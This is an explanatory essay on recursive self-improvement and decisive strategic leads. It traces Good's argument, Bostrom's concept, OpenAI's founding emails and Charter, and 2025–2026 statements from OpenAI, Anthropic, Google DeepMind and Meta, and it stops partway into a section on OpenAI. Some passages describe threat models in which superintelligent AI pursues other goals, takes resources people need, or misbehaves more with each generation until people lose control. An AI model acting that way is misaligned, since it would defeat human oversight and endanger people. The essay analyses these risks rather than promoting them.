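# What AI companies say about recursive self-improvement, and what a decisive lead would mean

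## What do "recursive self-improvement" and "decisive lead" mean?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems do the work of developing more capable AI systems, which then do that work better. For decades, mostly philosophers and futurists discussed the idea. Now frontier companies, which train models at or near the highest capability yet reached, also discuss it in public statements. These companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, already use AI to do much of their own programming and experimenting.

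Recursive self-improvement matters outside the industry partly because it might affect competition. If AI speeds up the development of better AI, a company or country that starts the process a few months before its rivals might gain a lead that they can't overcome. People use both "recursive self-improvement" and "decisive lead" loosely, and some of the public disagreement about them is over what the terms mean.

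### How companies build a frontier model

A frontier model such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on an enormous number of values set during training. The main training run is expensive, but much of the human labour comes before it.

Suppose a researcher suspects that filtering the training text differently would let a model learn more from the same amount of computing. Someone has to decide that the idea deserves time and chips, write the code, and try it on small models. The team then interprets the results, which may well be ambiguous, and repeats the trial at a larger scale. If the gain persists, engineers build the change into the main training run and watch the run for crashes and odd behaviour. Finally, the company tests what the model can do and how safely it behaves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's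 account of how its researchers use AI, describes much the same sequence and warns that a failure at any point can delay the whole loop.

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tries to list all the work that AI R&D involves. It divides the work into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate) and more than sixty tasks, and rates AI's contribution to each task from 0 to 5. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 2, it speeds up parts of the task while a person leads. At 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, and at 5 it needs little or no human involvement. The ratings are the authors' judgement, and they concede that future AI might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research. The list mainly helps readers avoid treating code, which is easy to count, as the whole job.

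Which steps AI can take over depends largely on whether the result can be checked. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that systems trained on their own output improve where answers are checkable, as in code and mathematics, and degrade where they are not. A program can be run against tests, but it is much harder to score whether a team has picked the right problem for the next three months.

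Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported a similar limit in the spring of 2026. It said Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out an experiment that somebody else had specified, but that large gaps remained in choosing goals, with early signs that they were narrowing. Researchers call the ability to choose goals "research taste", meaning judgement about which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and which results to trust.

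Taste is one constraint. Another is compute, the chips and computing time that every experiment needs for training and testing. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, points out that even digital researchers working at superhuman speed would have to wait for larger and larger experiments to finish.

### Three degrees of automation

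At the lowest degree, AI assists researchers. A person decides what to do, asks a model for code or an explanation, and reviews the result. Chen and colleagues call this "human-in-the-loop".

At the next level, AI does most of the research under human direction. In one Anthropic project, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed and tested hypotheses, designed every experiment, and shared their findings with one another. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. Chen and colleagues use "human-on-the-loop" for looser supervision, in which an automatic check such as a test suite evaluates each change, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy.

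In full RSI, the end point, an AI system designs and trains its own successor without human involvement, though people might still own the buildings and pay for the electricity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, makes the same point about "autonomous" RSI, a slightly weaker condition with limited human direction, and says that anyone who claims it should specify how much human involvement remains and where. Where humans remain involved also matters for safety. Fortune (2026) reported that many safety experts fear RSI because alignment (making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend) might not keep up with the other capabilities.

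RSI can run through an organisation of agents, people, automated tests and data centres, as long as the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. It doesn't require a single program rewriting its own code, which is how it is popularly pictured. The loop doesn't have to run through code at all. Genewein and colleagues distinguish better designs from two other routes: better data, where one generation's output becomes the next one's training material, and better division of labour among many agents.

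Their example of the data route is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go by learning from its own games. Its self-improvement was limited, because it improved against a fixed standard, the rules of the game, and its skill at Go didn't help anyone build a better AlphaZero. Chen and colleagues call improvement against a fixed outside standard "bounded self-refinement", and nearly all the papers they surveyed study it. They add that outsiders can see the frontier companies' work only when those companies publish it, so the survey may miss the most advanced work.

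For the same reason, a rising share of AI-written code does not by itself establish RSI. The code has to make the next system better at research, and that system has to do the same for its successor. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* stresses this requirement. So do the sceptics in *RSI Is the New AGI*, a critical article on DeepLearning.AI's site, who see a large gap between agents that carry out engineers' requests and agents that manage the entire effort.

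Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for the highest of these degrees. It defines it as an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds that "we are not there yet". OpenAI also has names for lower degrees. Its "automated research intern", a goal it says it reached by September 2026, handles "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take an experienced person several days. Its next goal, an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, would advance deep learning and alignment under human supervision. Because humans supervise both, they belong with directed research, the intern near the bottom of that range and the researcher near the top. OpenAI speaks separately of "full RSI", which it says it does not yet know how to reach safely.

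OpenAI also uses the bare term more freely. In a statement quoted by gentic.news, it claims "early signs" of RSI in today's systems, "where AI development is itself accelerated by AI". Yet in a job advertisement for the team that prepares for severe risks, OpenAI describes RSI as something that accelerated development "may culminate in". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) defines RSI about as loosely as the statement does, as "when AI systems help train their successors". By that standard the process began some time ago, and Genewein and colleagues agree that weak, non-autonomous loops are arguably running already. So when OpenAI reports early signs of RSI and Anthropic says it has not arrived, they may well be describing the same situation.

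Another definition is based on speed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, tracks "AI Self-improvement" as a category of risk alongside biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. According to *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, one sign that a model has crossed the category's highest threshold is a fivefold acceleration in progress from one generation to the next, sustained for several months. The post objects that OpenAI never says how to measure a "generational improvement". Speed also doesn't measure how much of the process is automated, since a company could reach a fivefold acceleration with people still choosing every goal, and a fully automatic loop could be slow.

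### Good's argument and its hidden premise

The argument that self-improvement would become a runaway process comes from the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good declined to guess what principles the later machines would use, because machines, not people, would devise them.

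Good called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Popular versions tend to drop this condition, but the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge quotes it in *Technological Singularity*. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but his argument does not depend on the date.

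Good's argument depends on an assumption he left unstated. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), a philosopher's reconstruction of the argument, calls it the "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Put more simply, each improvement must leave the next one no harder for the improved machine to make, and the margin of improvement must not shrink away to nothing.

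Some arithmetic shows how much hangs on this. Let g₁, g₂ and so on be the fractional gain that each generation makes over the last. After n generations, ability stands at

(1 + g₁) × (1 + g₂) × … × (1 + gₙ)

times its starting level. If every gain is 10 percent, ability passes ten times the starting level by the 25th generation and keeps climbing. Now take Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, in which a gain of 10 percent leads to one of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Each machine is still better than its designer, for ever. But the product never gets beyond about 1.21, so the whole "explosion" comes to a 21 percent improvement.

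Besides diminishing returns, the thesis could fail if intelligence has an upper limit or if more intelligent systems are not better designers. Chalmers replies that the thesis only needs to hold for enough steps to get far beyond human level. It also doesn't have to be about intelligence in general. Programming skill would be enough, if better programmers build still better programmers and if improving that skill also improves the other abilities people care about. Chalmers also notes that the loop could in principle start below human level. Anyone who sees the beginnings of RSI in current coding agents has to assume this.

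*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) restates the premise as a threshold. It defines a quantity, R, that compares the extra research productivity an improvement brings with the rising difficulty of further progress. According to the paper, gains amplify from one development cycle to the next once R passes 1, at whatever level of intelligence that happens, and existing evaluations do not yet show how a gain in AI research ability affects the productivity of later development. Genewein and colleagues also list "research gets harder" among the possible bottlenecks, but note that more capable systems may need fewer experiments. Good's reasoning alone cannot establish which effect is larger, so answering that question requires data and growth models.

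Chalmers distinguishes this from a "speed explosion", in which machines get faster but not smarter. Suppose chip designers are programs that run on the newest chips, and each doubling of computing speed takes them two years of work as they experience it. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and the total never exceeds four years. Physical limits would stop the doublings long before the series ended.

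### From a capability lead to a decisive lead

A capability lead is how far one developer's best model, released or not, is ahead of another's. Measured in time, it is the number of months a follower (a company or state trying to catch up) needs to match the leader's current best model. Measured in performance, it is how much more the leader's best model can do than the follower's on the same date.

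When progress speeds up, a lead of the same number of months becomes a larger gap in capability. Anthropic says the length of task that AI models can reliably complete on their own used to double every seven months and now doubles roughly every four. If a follower is twelve months behind, the leader's model would handle tasks a little over three times as long as the follower's at the old pace, and eight times as long at the new pace. Outsiders may also misjudge the size of a lead, because companies use models internally before they release them, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

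The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage", from *Superintelligence* (2014), is the usual reference point for how large a lead has to be before it changes who holds power. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a chapter guide to the book, gives the definition as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". Bostrom distinguishes having such an advantage from using it. A project that used it could form a "singleton", a single global decision-making agency strong enough to solve all the major coordination problems.

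In Bostrom's view, past technology projects tended to lead their nearest rivals by a few months to a few years. A fast enough intelligence explosion could make even that gap decisive, since the runner-up might still be far inferior when the leader reached superintelligence. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who wrote a reply for the same guide, thought this unlikely without a very abrupt jump. New technologies usually spread, and he estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world.

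Bostrom's standard is very high, and what it takes to meet it changes over time. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* observes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today, and that domination may be much harder than destruction. An AI system could therefore be catastrophically dangerous, or enormously capable, without giving anyone a decisive advantage. Grace imagines an AI whose copies together outperform the rest of humanity but answer to different owners across society, so no single party holds the power. A company that sells its best model to any customer goes some way towards creating that situation.

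In business, "winning" usually means a market lead, with more customers or more revenue than rivals. A company can gain one through price, distribution or a familiar name, and can lose it when a rival releases its next product. A lead that rivals cannot close requires the leader to keep improving at least as fast as they do, even while they copy its methods, hire its staff and buy more chips. A self-improvement loop that met Good's hidden premise might make that possible.

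Even so, such a company would have its offices, employees and power supply in some country. Christiano thought a government would be more likely to confiscate an economically dominant firm's assets than the firm would be to start seizing the world's resources without serious repercussions. Bostrom also expected that large powers might monitor AI projects or take them over if they saw an intelligence explosion coming. To gain power over states, a company would have to be able to coerce governments, or disable their defences, before they could respond. A lead is decisive only when rivals can neither catch up nor stop the leader from imposing its will.

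Race dynamics are the pressure on each competitor to move faster or take more risk because others might get there first. Competitors can feel this pressure even if none of them wants to race and all of them are wrong about what winning would bring. Anthropic writes that slowing AI development would probably be good if it were possible, but that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

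## What did AI companies say about self-improvement and winning before 2026?

Anthropic's worry about the least cautious developers resembles one that OpenAI's founders had about Google in 2015, before Anthropic existed. That worry was one of their main reasons for starting a lab. Sam Altman, one of those founders, was writing about self-improving machines before OpenAI existed, and at the time he wanted governments to restrict them.

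### Altman's posts and the founding of OpenAI

In early 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up funding firm Y Combinator, wrote two blog posts for the general public, which *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence* reprints in full. In the first he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought it could be dangerous without being malicious, because it might pursue some other goal and take the resources people live on. He also gave recursive self-improvement as a reason to distrust forecasts. Progress might look slow "and then all of a sudden go vertical", so he found it hard to say whether such machines were ten years away or a hundred.

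The second post asked governments, above all the US government, to regulate AI development. Altman wanted companies to show regulators periodically what their systems could do. He suggested that, past a certain point, the law could confine development to computers with no network connection and require human intervention before each new round of self-improvement. He doubted that this would prevent much besides accidents. But he expected a great deal to depend on the first such system, and hoped regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". He thought American companies had a large enough head start that a little regulation would not hand the lead to another country. He especially thanked Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, for comments on the drafts.

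By May, Altman was thinking about building the technology himself. He wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, a London lab that aimed to build general AI, the year before. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects it with many others. The founders wrote these messages privately to one another, which makes them unusually frank, but they are a selection released by people in the middle of a legal fight.

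In June Altman said the mission was to "create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment". He thought the safest future was one in which many people held the technology. The plan from the start was to get there first and then share the advantage. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open* quotes Altman's public argument that many AIs would probably keep the occasional bad actor in check, whereas nothing could counteract a single AI "a billion times more powerful than anything else". The essay objects that Altman talks about who will "use" such a system as if it were a microwave, when the harder problem is controlling it at all.

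In January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is redacted in the released version, sent the essay containing that objection to Musk, and Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who led OpenAI's research, replied. He summarised the essay's concern as a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump to overwhelming ability. If that happened and safe AI were harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help anyone unscrupulous with enough hardware. Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, though sharing was still useful for recruitment. Musk answered "Yup". In March, Greg Brockman, another co-founder, drafted a milder answer for Wired magazine, saying it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately.

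Fear of DeepMind also affected pay. When Brockman asked in February 2016 how much to offer recruits, Musk told him to offer more or "we will get whipped by Deepmind". He accused DeepMind of having a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The emails include no account of what DeepMind had done to prompt this description.

### The 2017 dispute over control

By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders thought they needed far more money than a non-profit could easily raise. In a July memo to Musk and Brockman, Sutskever listed what it would take to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do. One item was to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". He thought exclusive access to chips from the start-up Cerebras could put OpenAI "far ahead of the competition". He also thought that in as little as four years, an overnight experiment might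 use enough computing power for there to be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", if somebody had found the right algorithm.

That month, Musk also sent round a news article about Beijing's AI plans and warned that "they will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". Brockman replied with a path for OpenAI: a non-profit until the end of 2017, then a for-profit that also built hardware, then a "government project", for which he wrote two question marks instead of a date.

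The talks about the for-profit broke down over who would run it. Musk wanted to be chief executive and to have control at the start, though he said his share of the votes would soon shrink as the board grew. On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman sent him and Altman an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create such a dictatorship, and said it therefore made no sense to set up a company in which Musk could become the dictator if he chose. Musk had told them he didn't want to control AGI, but they said the negotiation had shown them that absolute control was extremely important to him. They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was really his main motivation.

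Musk replied nine minutes later that he'd had enough, and that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying.

The two men's argument applies to any person or company with a decisive lead, not just to Musk. If such a lead is dangerous, good intentions at the outset are a poor safeguard, because whoever holds it can change their mind and nobody else can make them give it up. Yet Sutskever had asked for an "overwhelming" advantage only ten weeks earlier, and in the email the two men proposed to change who controlled OpenAI, not whether it should try to get that far ahead. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* describes this power struggle as central to the later court case. OpenAI says Musk left when he didn't get majority equity and full control. By the time it published that account, Musk was running a competitor, xAI, so neither side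 was a neutral witness.

In January 2018, Musk told his co-founders that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, who then ran AI work at Tesla, Musk's car company, added that open research might be making things worse, since Google could copy any advance and apply it at a larger scale. Brockman wanted to expand, but he also wrote that OpenAI should be unwilling to destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race", and that "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". Musk left the board in February.

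### The promise to stop competing

That April, according to Willison, OpenAI first published its Charter, a public statement of principles. OpenAI said it was concerned that the last stage of AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI said it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the specifics case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

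OpenAI addressed the Charter to the public but also used it in agreements with its investors and employees. In March 2019, Altman sent Musk a draft announcement of a new company that would cap investors' returns. According to the draft, all investors and employees signed agreements that put the company's obligation to the Charter first, even if that cost them some or all of their stake.

The clause is an unusually direct response to race dynamics, since it would have OpenAI give up the race at the point where winning looked most valuable. But it would be hard to apply. If a rival's leaders announced that they expected to reach AGI within two years, OpenAI would first need to estimate whether the rival's chance of success was above one half, without seeing its unreleased models and knowing that companies have commercial reasons to sound confident. It would also need to know what counted as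 success. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but it gives no test, and people could argue for years about what "most" work is. (The version that Altman had sent Musk a week before publication covered only "creative" work.) The same uncertainty affected OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, under which, as Willison recounts, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once AGI arrived. That provision appeared to end in April 2026.

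The phrase "before we do" could also let OpenAI keep competing in a close race. If it put the rival's chances at 55 percent and its own at 60, it could reasonably conclude that the rival was not ahead. The clause gives clear guidance when one project is well in front, but the pressure to cut corners is likely to be greatest when the race is close. OpenAI would also judge whether its competitor was "value-aligned", and in 2017 its founders had struggled to agree on whether they could trust one another. Recursive self-improvement would make the timing harder. If AI sped up AI research enough, a project could go from unlikely to nearly finished in much less than two years, leaving little time to negotiate a case-by-case agreement.

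Its legal force is also limited. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware required the new company to adopt the Charter, including the promise to stop and assist, according to *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that had opposed the original plan. The group welcomed this but pointed out that the promise wasn't legally binding because it wasn't in the company's certificate of incorporation.

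Six months later, Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, set out five principles for OpenAI but did not repeat the promise. He expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is much looser than the 2018 wording, because it doesn't specify what would trigger this cooperation and OpenAI could collaborate on safety while still competing.

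### The 2023 essays and Anthropic's pitch to investors

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave OpenAI's plans for AGI a much larger audience. In February 2023 Altman published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which connects self-improvement and a decisive lead more closely than his earlier public writing had. He wrote that AGI able to accelerate its own progress might bring major changes "surprisingly quickly", and that even if the transition began slowly, OpenAI expected the final stages to go fast. He thought a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe, so it would probably be important for AGI developers to coordinate and slow down "at critical junctures". Altman cited the Charter's promise as one way OpenAI had tried to give itself the right incentives.

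The feared winner had been Google in 2015 and Hassabis or Musk in 2017, but Altman now warned that "an autocratic regime with a decisive superintelligence lead" could do grievous harm to the world, as could a superintelligent AI whose goals were wrong. The warning about an autocratic regime gives readers a reason to want somebody else to lead, whereas the 2017 warning about Musk was a reason to distrust anyone in the lead, including OpenAI.

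Altman also argued that OpenAI should release increasingly powerful systems one after another, because people and institutions need time to adapt. *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a critical response on the blog Astral Codex Ten, pointed out that this doesn't support research at full speed. A company that wanted society to adapt would release one system, then wait until people had adjusted and safety researchers had learned what they could before releasing the next. OpenAI had instead released ChatGPT in late November and helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February. The objection is fair, because releasing models in steps avoids a single big surprise but doesn't give people more time if the steps come every few months.

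In May 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, which was aimed at governments as well as the public. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. To help the leading developers coordinate, they suggested that governments could set up a joint project, or the developers could agree to limit the yearly growth of frontier AI capability. They also wanted an international body, like the one that inspects nuclear facilities, with the power to inspect and audit the most capable systems. They thought tracking computing and energy use might make this enforceable.

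OpenAI's essay then explained why the company was building the technology despite the risks. It predicted large benefits. It also argued that stopping would be "unintuitively risky and difficult", because costs were falling every year and more groups were joining in, and that even a global surveillance regime might not be enough. This is a more detailed version of Altman's 2015 argument to Musk, and it has the same gap. Even if nobody can stop superintelligence, one more developer makes the outcome safer only if it is more careful than the others and doesn't make them hurry. The essay doesn't argue that OpenAI meets either condition.

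Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Core views on AI safety*, published in March 2023, the company said they did so because AI's impact might be comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, and "we aren't confident it will go well". It conceded that almost everybody who had made such a claim about their own work had been wrong. In a version posted to an online forum used by AI safety researchers, *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, it warned that rapid progress might set off "competitive races" in which corporations or nations deployed systems they couldn't trust. Kaplan, a co-founder, later repeated the main argument, including the admission about past predictions, in a written statement to the US Senate.

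In April 2023, the technology news site TechCrunch obtained documents from Anthropic's fundraising. As AIwire (2023) relayed, Anthropic was trying to raise $300 million at a valuation of $4.1 billion, and told investors that its future models "could begin to automate large portions of the economy". It also predicted that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

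That sentence has become one of the best-known things an AI company has written about winning, and it is easy to read too much into it. Anthropic wrote "companies", so it apparently expected several leaders. "Anyone" might mean only newcomers, or it might include established rivals such as OpenAI. Either way, Anthropic was describing a lasting lead in capability, not power over governments. The sentence doesn't explain why the lead would last. Recursive self-improvement is one possible mechanism, and revenue that pays for the next, larger training run is another. The deck did mention "AI self-teaching", but this referred to a training method in which a model critiques its own answers against written principles, which is far from automating research.

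A pitch deck is meant to raise money, so it is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders privately believed and better evidence of what they thought investors would pay for. Within about a month, Anthropic had warned researchers about competitive races and asked investors to fund its part in one. These positions are not strictly contradictory, since a company might think that a race is dangerous and that it should still be among the leaders. But anyone who believed the deck, including investors in every rival company, would have had good reason to fund more computing before 2025.

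### Self-improvement in 2025

Until 2025, the companies wrote about self-improvement as something that might happen. That year they began to report early forms of it, and in April OpenAI added self-improvement to the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework. The companies also continued to discuss leads. In January 2025, Amodei published an essay on US export controls that tied chips to the balance of power with China.

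Google DeepMind gave the most concrete report in May, in a blog post and a technical paper on AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on Google's Gemini models. People supply a program and an automatic way to score it. Gemini proposes changes to the code, the system runs and scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to run one of the matrix multiplications in Gemini's own training 23 percent faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. It also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers on average 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing resources.

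In this case, a model did help speed up the training of its successors, but the effect was small. Halving the training time would take about 69 successive savings of 1 percent, and later savings might be harder to find than the first. AlphaEvolve also needs a way to score results automatically, and speed is among the easiest things in AI research to score. People still decided which code was worth speeding up.

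In June, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, a post on his personal blog, that AI which helps researchers build better AI was "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He said scientists were already reporting that AI made them two or three times as productive, and that the rate of progress would be very different if AI allowed "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month". Both Altman and Fortune (2025) distinguished people using AI tools, which is what he meant, from a system improving itself without human involvement. His productivity figure was based on what scientists had told OpenAI, not on measurement, and wasn't specifically about AI research.

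Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, went a little further at the end of July in an open letter about "personal superintelligence". He wrote that Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", and that the improvement was slow but undeniable. He gave no figures and did not describe the systems. Zuckerberg addressed the letter to the public, but Meta published it on the day of its quarterly results, in a summer when it was offering AI researchers enormous pay packages, so it was presumably also meant for investors and potential recruits. He contrasted his plan to give everybody a superintelligence of their own with the approach of rivals who, he said, wanted to direct it centrally. Altman had described a similar aim to Musk in 2015, though his company was now one of those rivals.

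On 28 October, the day OpenAI completed its restructuring, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, announced two internal goals in a public livestream: an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI says it met the first goal. Fortune later described the second as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. Altman said that OpenAI might completely fail, but that the public should know about goals with such large possible effects.

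In *AI progress and recommendations*, published in November for policymakers and the public, OpenAI called the risks of superintelligent systems potentially catastrophic. It hoped safety research could inform global decisions, such as whether "the whole field should slow development" as it neared systems capable of recursive self-improvement. In 2023 OpenAI had written that slowing down at critical junctures would probably be important, but it now presented this as an open question. Less than two weeks earlier, it had published its own timetable for automating research.

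The December statement appeared in *Hello World*, the first post on a new OpenAI blog. OpenAI said its research looked for safe ways to build and release more powerful systems, and singled out "AI capable of recursive self-improvement". It wanted such systems to stay controllable and open to audit. This time it was writing mainly for other researchers, and described the blog as a "lab notebook" for work too early or too narrow for a full paper.

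## What do AI companies say about self-improvement in 2026?

In December 2025, OpenAI described its work on self-improving AI on a blog for other researchers. Nine months later, its chief scientist told the general public that OpenAI was focusing its research on self-improvement, and explained why. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also became more specific during 2026. All three companies say that AI already speeds up their work, and none says that it has reached full recursive self-improvement. They differ on when that might happen, whether they are aiming for it, and what work people would still do.

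### Anthropic's forecast and its three futures

In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at 60 percent or more. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he described someone telling a system to make a better version of itself, and the system doing so "completely autonomously". That is very close to Anthropic's definition of recursive self-improvement (RSI), so Clark was forecasting full RSI rather than just more help with coding.

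Clark's forecast covers any developer's system. The successor has to be better, but Clark didn't say by how much or how long training it would take. A system that spent a year producing a slightly better successor would satisfy the forecast, even if the next improvement were only half as large. Clark could therefore be right without anything like Good's intelligence explosion.

Clark heads the Anthropic Institute, which Axios describes as partly a research group and partly an early-warning system. The institute's five-page research agenda, published the same week, does use the phrase "intelligence explosion". Its questions include how to run a "fire drill" for one, an exercise that would test the decisions of company leaders, boards and governments, and whether rival countries need something like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Anthropic also commits in the agenda to publishing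 more about how AI tools speed up its own work. Axios fairly pointed out that all this suits a company that brands itself as the responsible one. Still, Clark's forecast has a date and a probability, so it exposes him to embarrassment that Zuckerberg didn't risk by claiming "glimpses" of self-improvement, although a single outcome can't refute a 60 percent forecast.

In June, Clark and a colleague, Marina Favaro, wrote *When AI builds itself* for the institute. They didn't repeat the 60 percent figure. Their timeline of how work at Anthropic has changed ends with models building and training models, a stage dated "20XX?". They say full RSI is not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for, and describe three possible futures.

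In one future, progress stalls, and the steep trends in Anthropic's data turn out to be the lower part of S-curves, which rise quickly and then flatten out. Anthropic suggests that more data and compute might be unable to produce the judgement of a great researcher. Progress would then have to wait for a new idea, such as a replacement for the Transformer, the design behind all current frontier models. A shortage of chips or electricity could also stall progress. Even then, Anthropic expects major changes, because most organisations have barely begun to use existing models. In the first weeks of a security project, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities, faster than people could patch them.

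Anthropic thinks progress is unlikely to stall, because every capability it can measure has followed the same curve and it hasn't yet seen that curve bend. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a quantity on the standard S-curve, called the logistic curve, is still growing at 90 percent of its original rate when it reaches 10 percent of its ceiling. In noisy data, that looks just like exponential growth. Anthropic says the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months. At that pace, it would grow tenfold in only 13 months, so if there is a ceiling, the data could give little warning of it.

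In another future, efficiency gains compound and AI does most of the development work, while people still set research directions and judge results. Anthropic thinks its evidence points to this future. It imagines companies of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, and warns that governments could use the same efficiency to watch whole populations.

The limit on this future is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing under which the parts of a process that haven't sped up cap the speed of the whole. Anthropic has already run into it, since people now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it. The law also allows a rough check on those imagined companies. Suppose people must still do a fraction f of the original work, and AI does the rest at no cost in human time. Each person can then get through at most

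1 / f

times as much work as before. Anthropic puts direction-setting at a single-digit percentage of the work. At 9 percent the limit is about 11 times, at 5 percent it is 20, and at 1 percent it is 100. For 100 people to match 10,000, the human share has to be no more than 1 percent, and to match 100,000 it has to be no more than 0.1 percent. The upper end of Anthropic's range therefore needs people to choose directions far faster than they do now, or AI to take over much of the choosing. If AI took over the choosing, the company would be most of the way to full RSI.

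The remaining future, full RSI, mainly assumes that AI systems become able to choose research goals as well as pursue them. The pace of AI development would then depend on compute and on how quickly the systems found ways to use it more efficiently. People would mostly oversee and check a growing "virtual lab" run by AI. Anthropic says it is least certain about what would happen to alignment. The models might discover solutions that people have missed, or be wise enough to stop. But today's occasional misbehaviour might grow with each generation of models and become harder for people to understand, until people lost control. Anthropic adds that people might fail to build the tools needed to tell which was happening.

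Even full RSI wouldn't speed up everything. Nobody could learn in a weekend how a drug affects people who take it for decades, and a smarter model couldn't change an election date set by a constitution.

Whether AI gets from compounding gains to full RSI depends heavily on research taste. Anthropic anticipates the objection that choosing problems is the most important part of research, and replies that breakthroughs such as the Transformer come years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which is the kind of work Claude now does well. This is a good argument for faster progress within the current approach but a much weaker one for full RSI, because incremental work could stop producing gains before the next breakthrough.

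Anthropic's other reply is that taste may be just another ability that models lack for a while and then pick up, as they did with explaining why a joke is funny. The comparison is suggestive, but models had an enormous amount of text from which to learn about jokes. Evidence that a research direction was good is scarcer and may take months to arrive.

It is unclear how far Anthropic shares Clark's forecast. The company gives no probabilities for the three futures. Anthropic could be heading for compounding gains now and still reach full RSI by the end of 2028, if compounding gains are a stage on the way to full RSI, but *When AI builds itself* doesn't commit the company to that.

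### OpenAI and *An Alien Mind*

In June, OpenAI published *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for US federal rules. OpenAI reports early signs of recursive self-improvement and says it expects these to "increase competitive pressures among developers and nations" and to create problems that existing institutions aren't equipped to handle (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, 2026).

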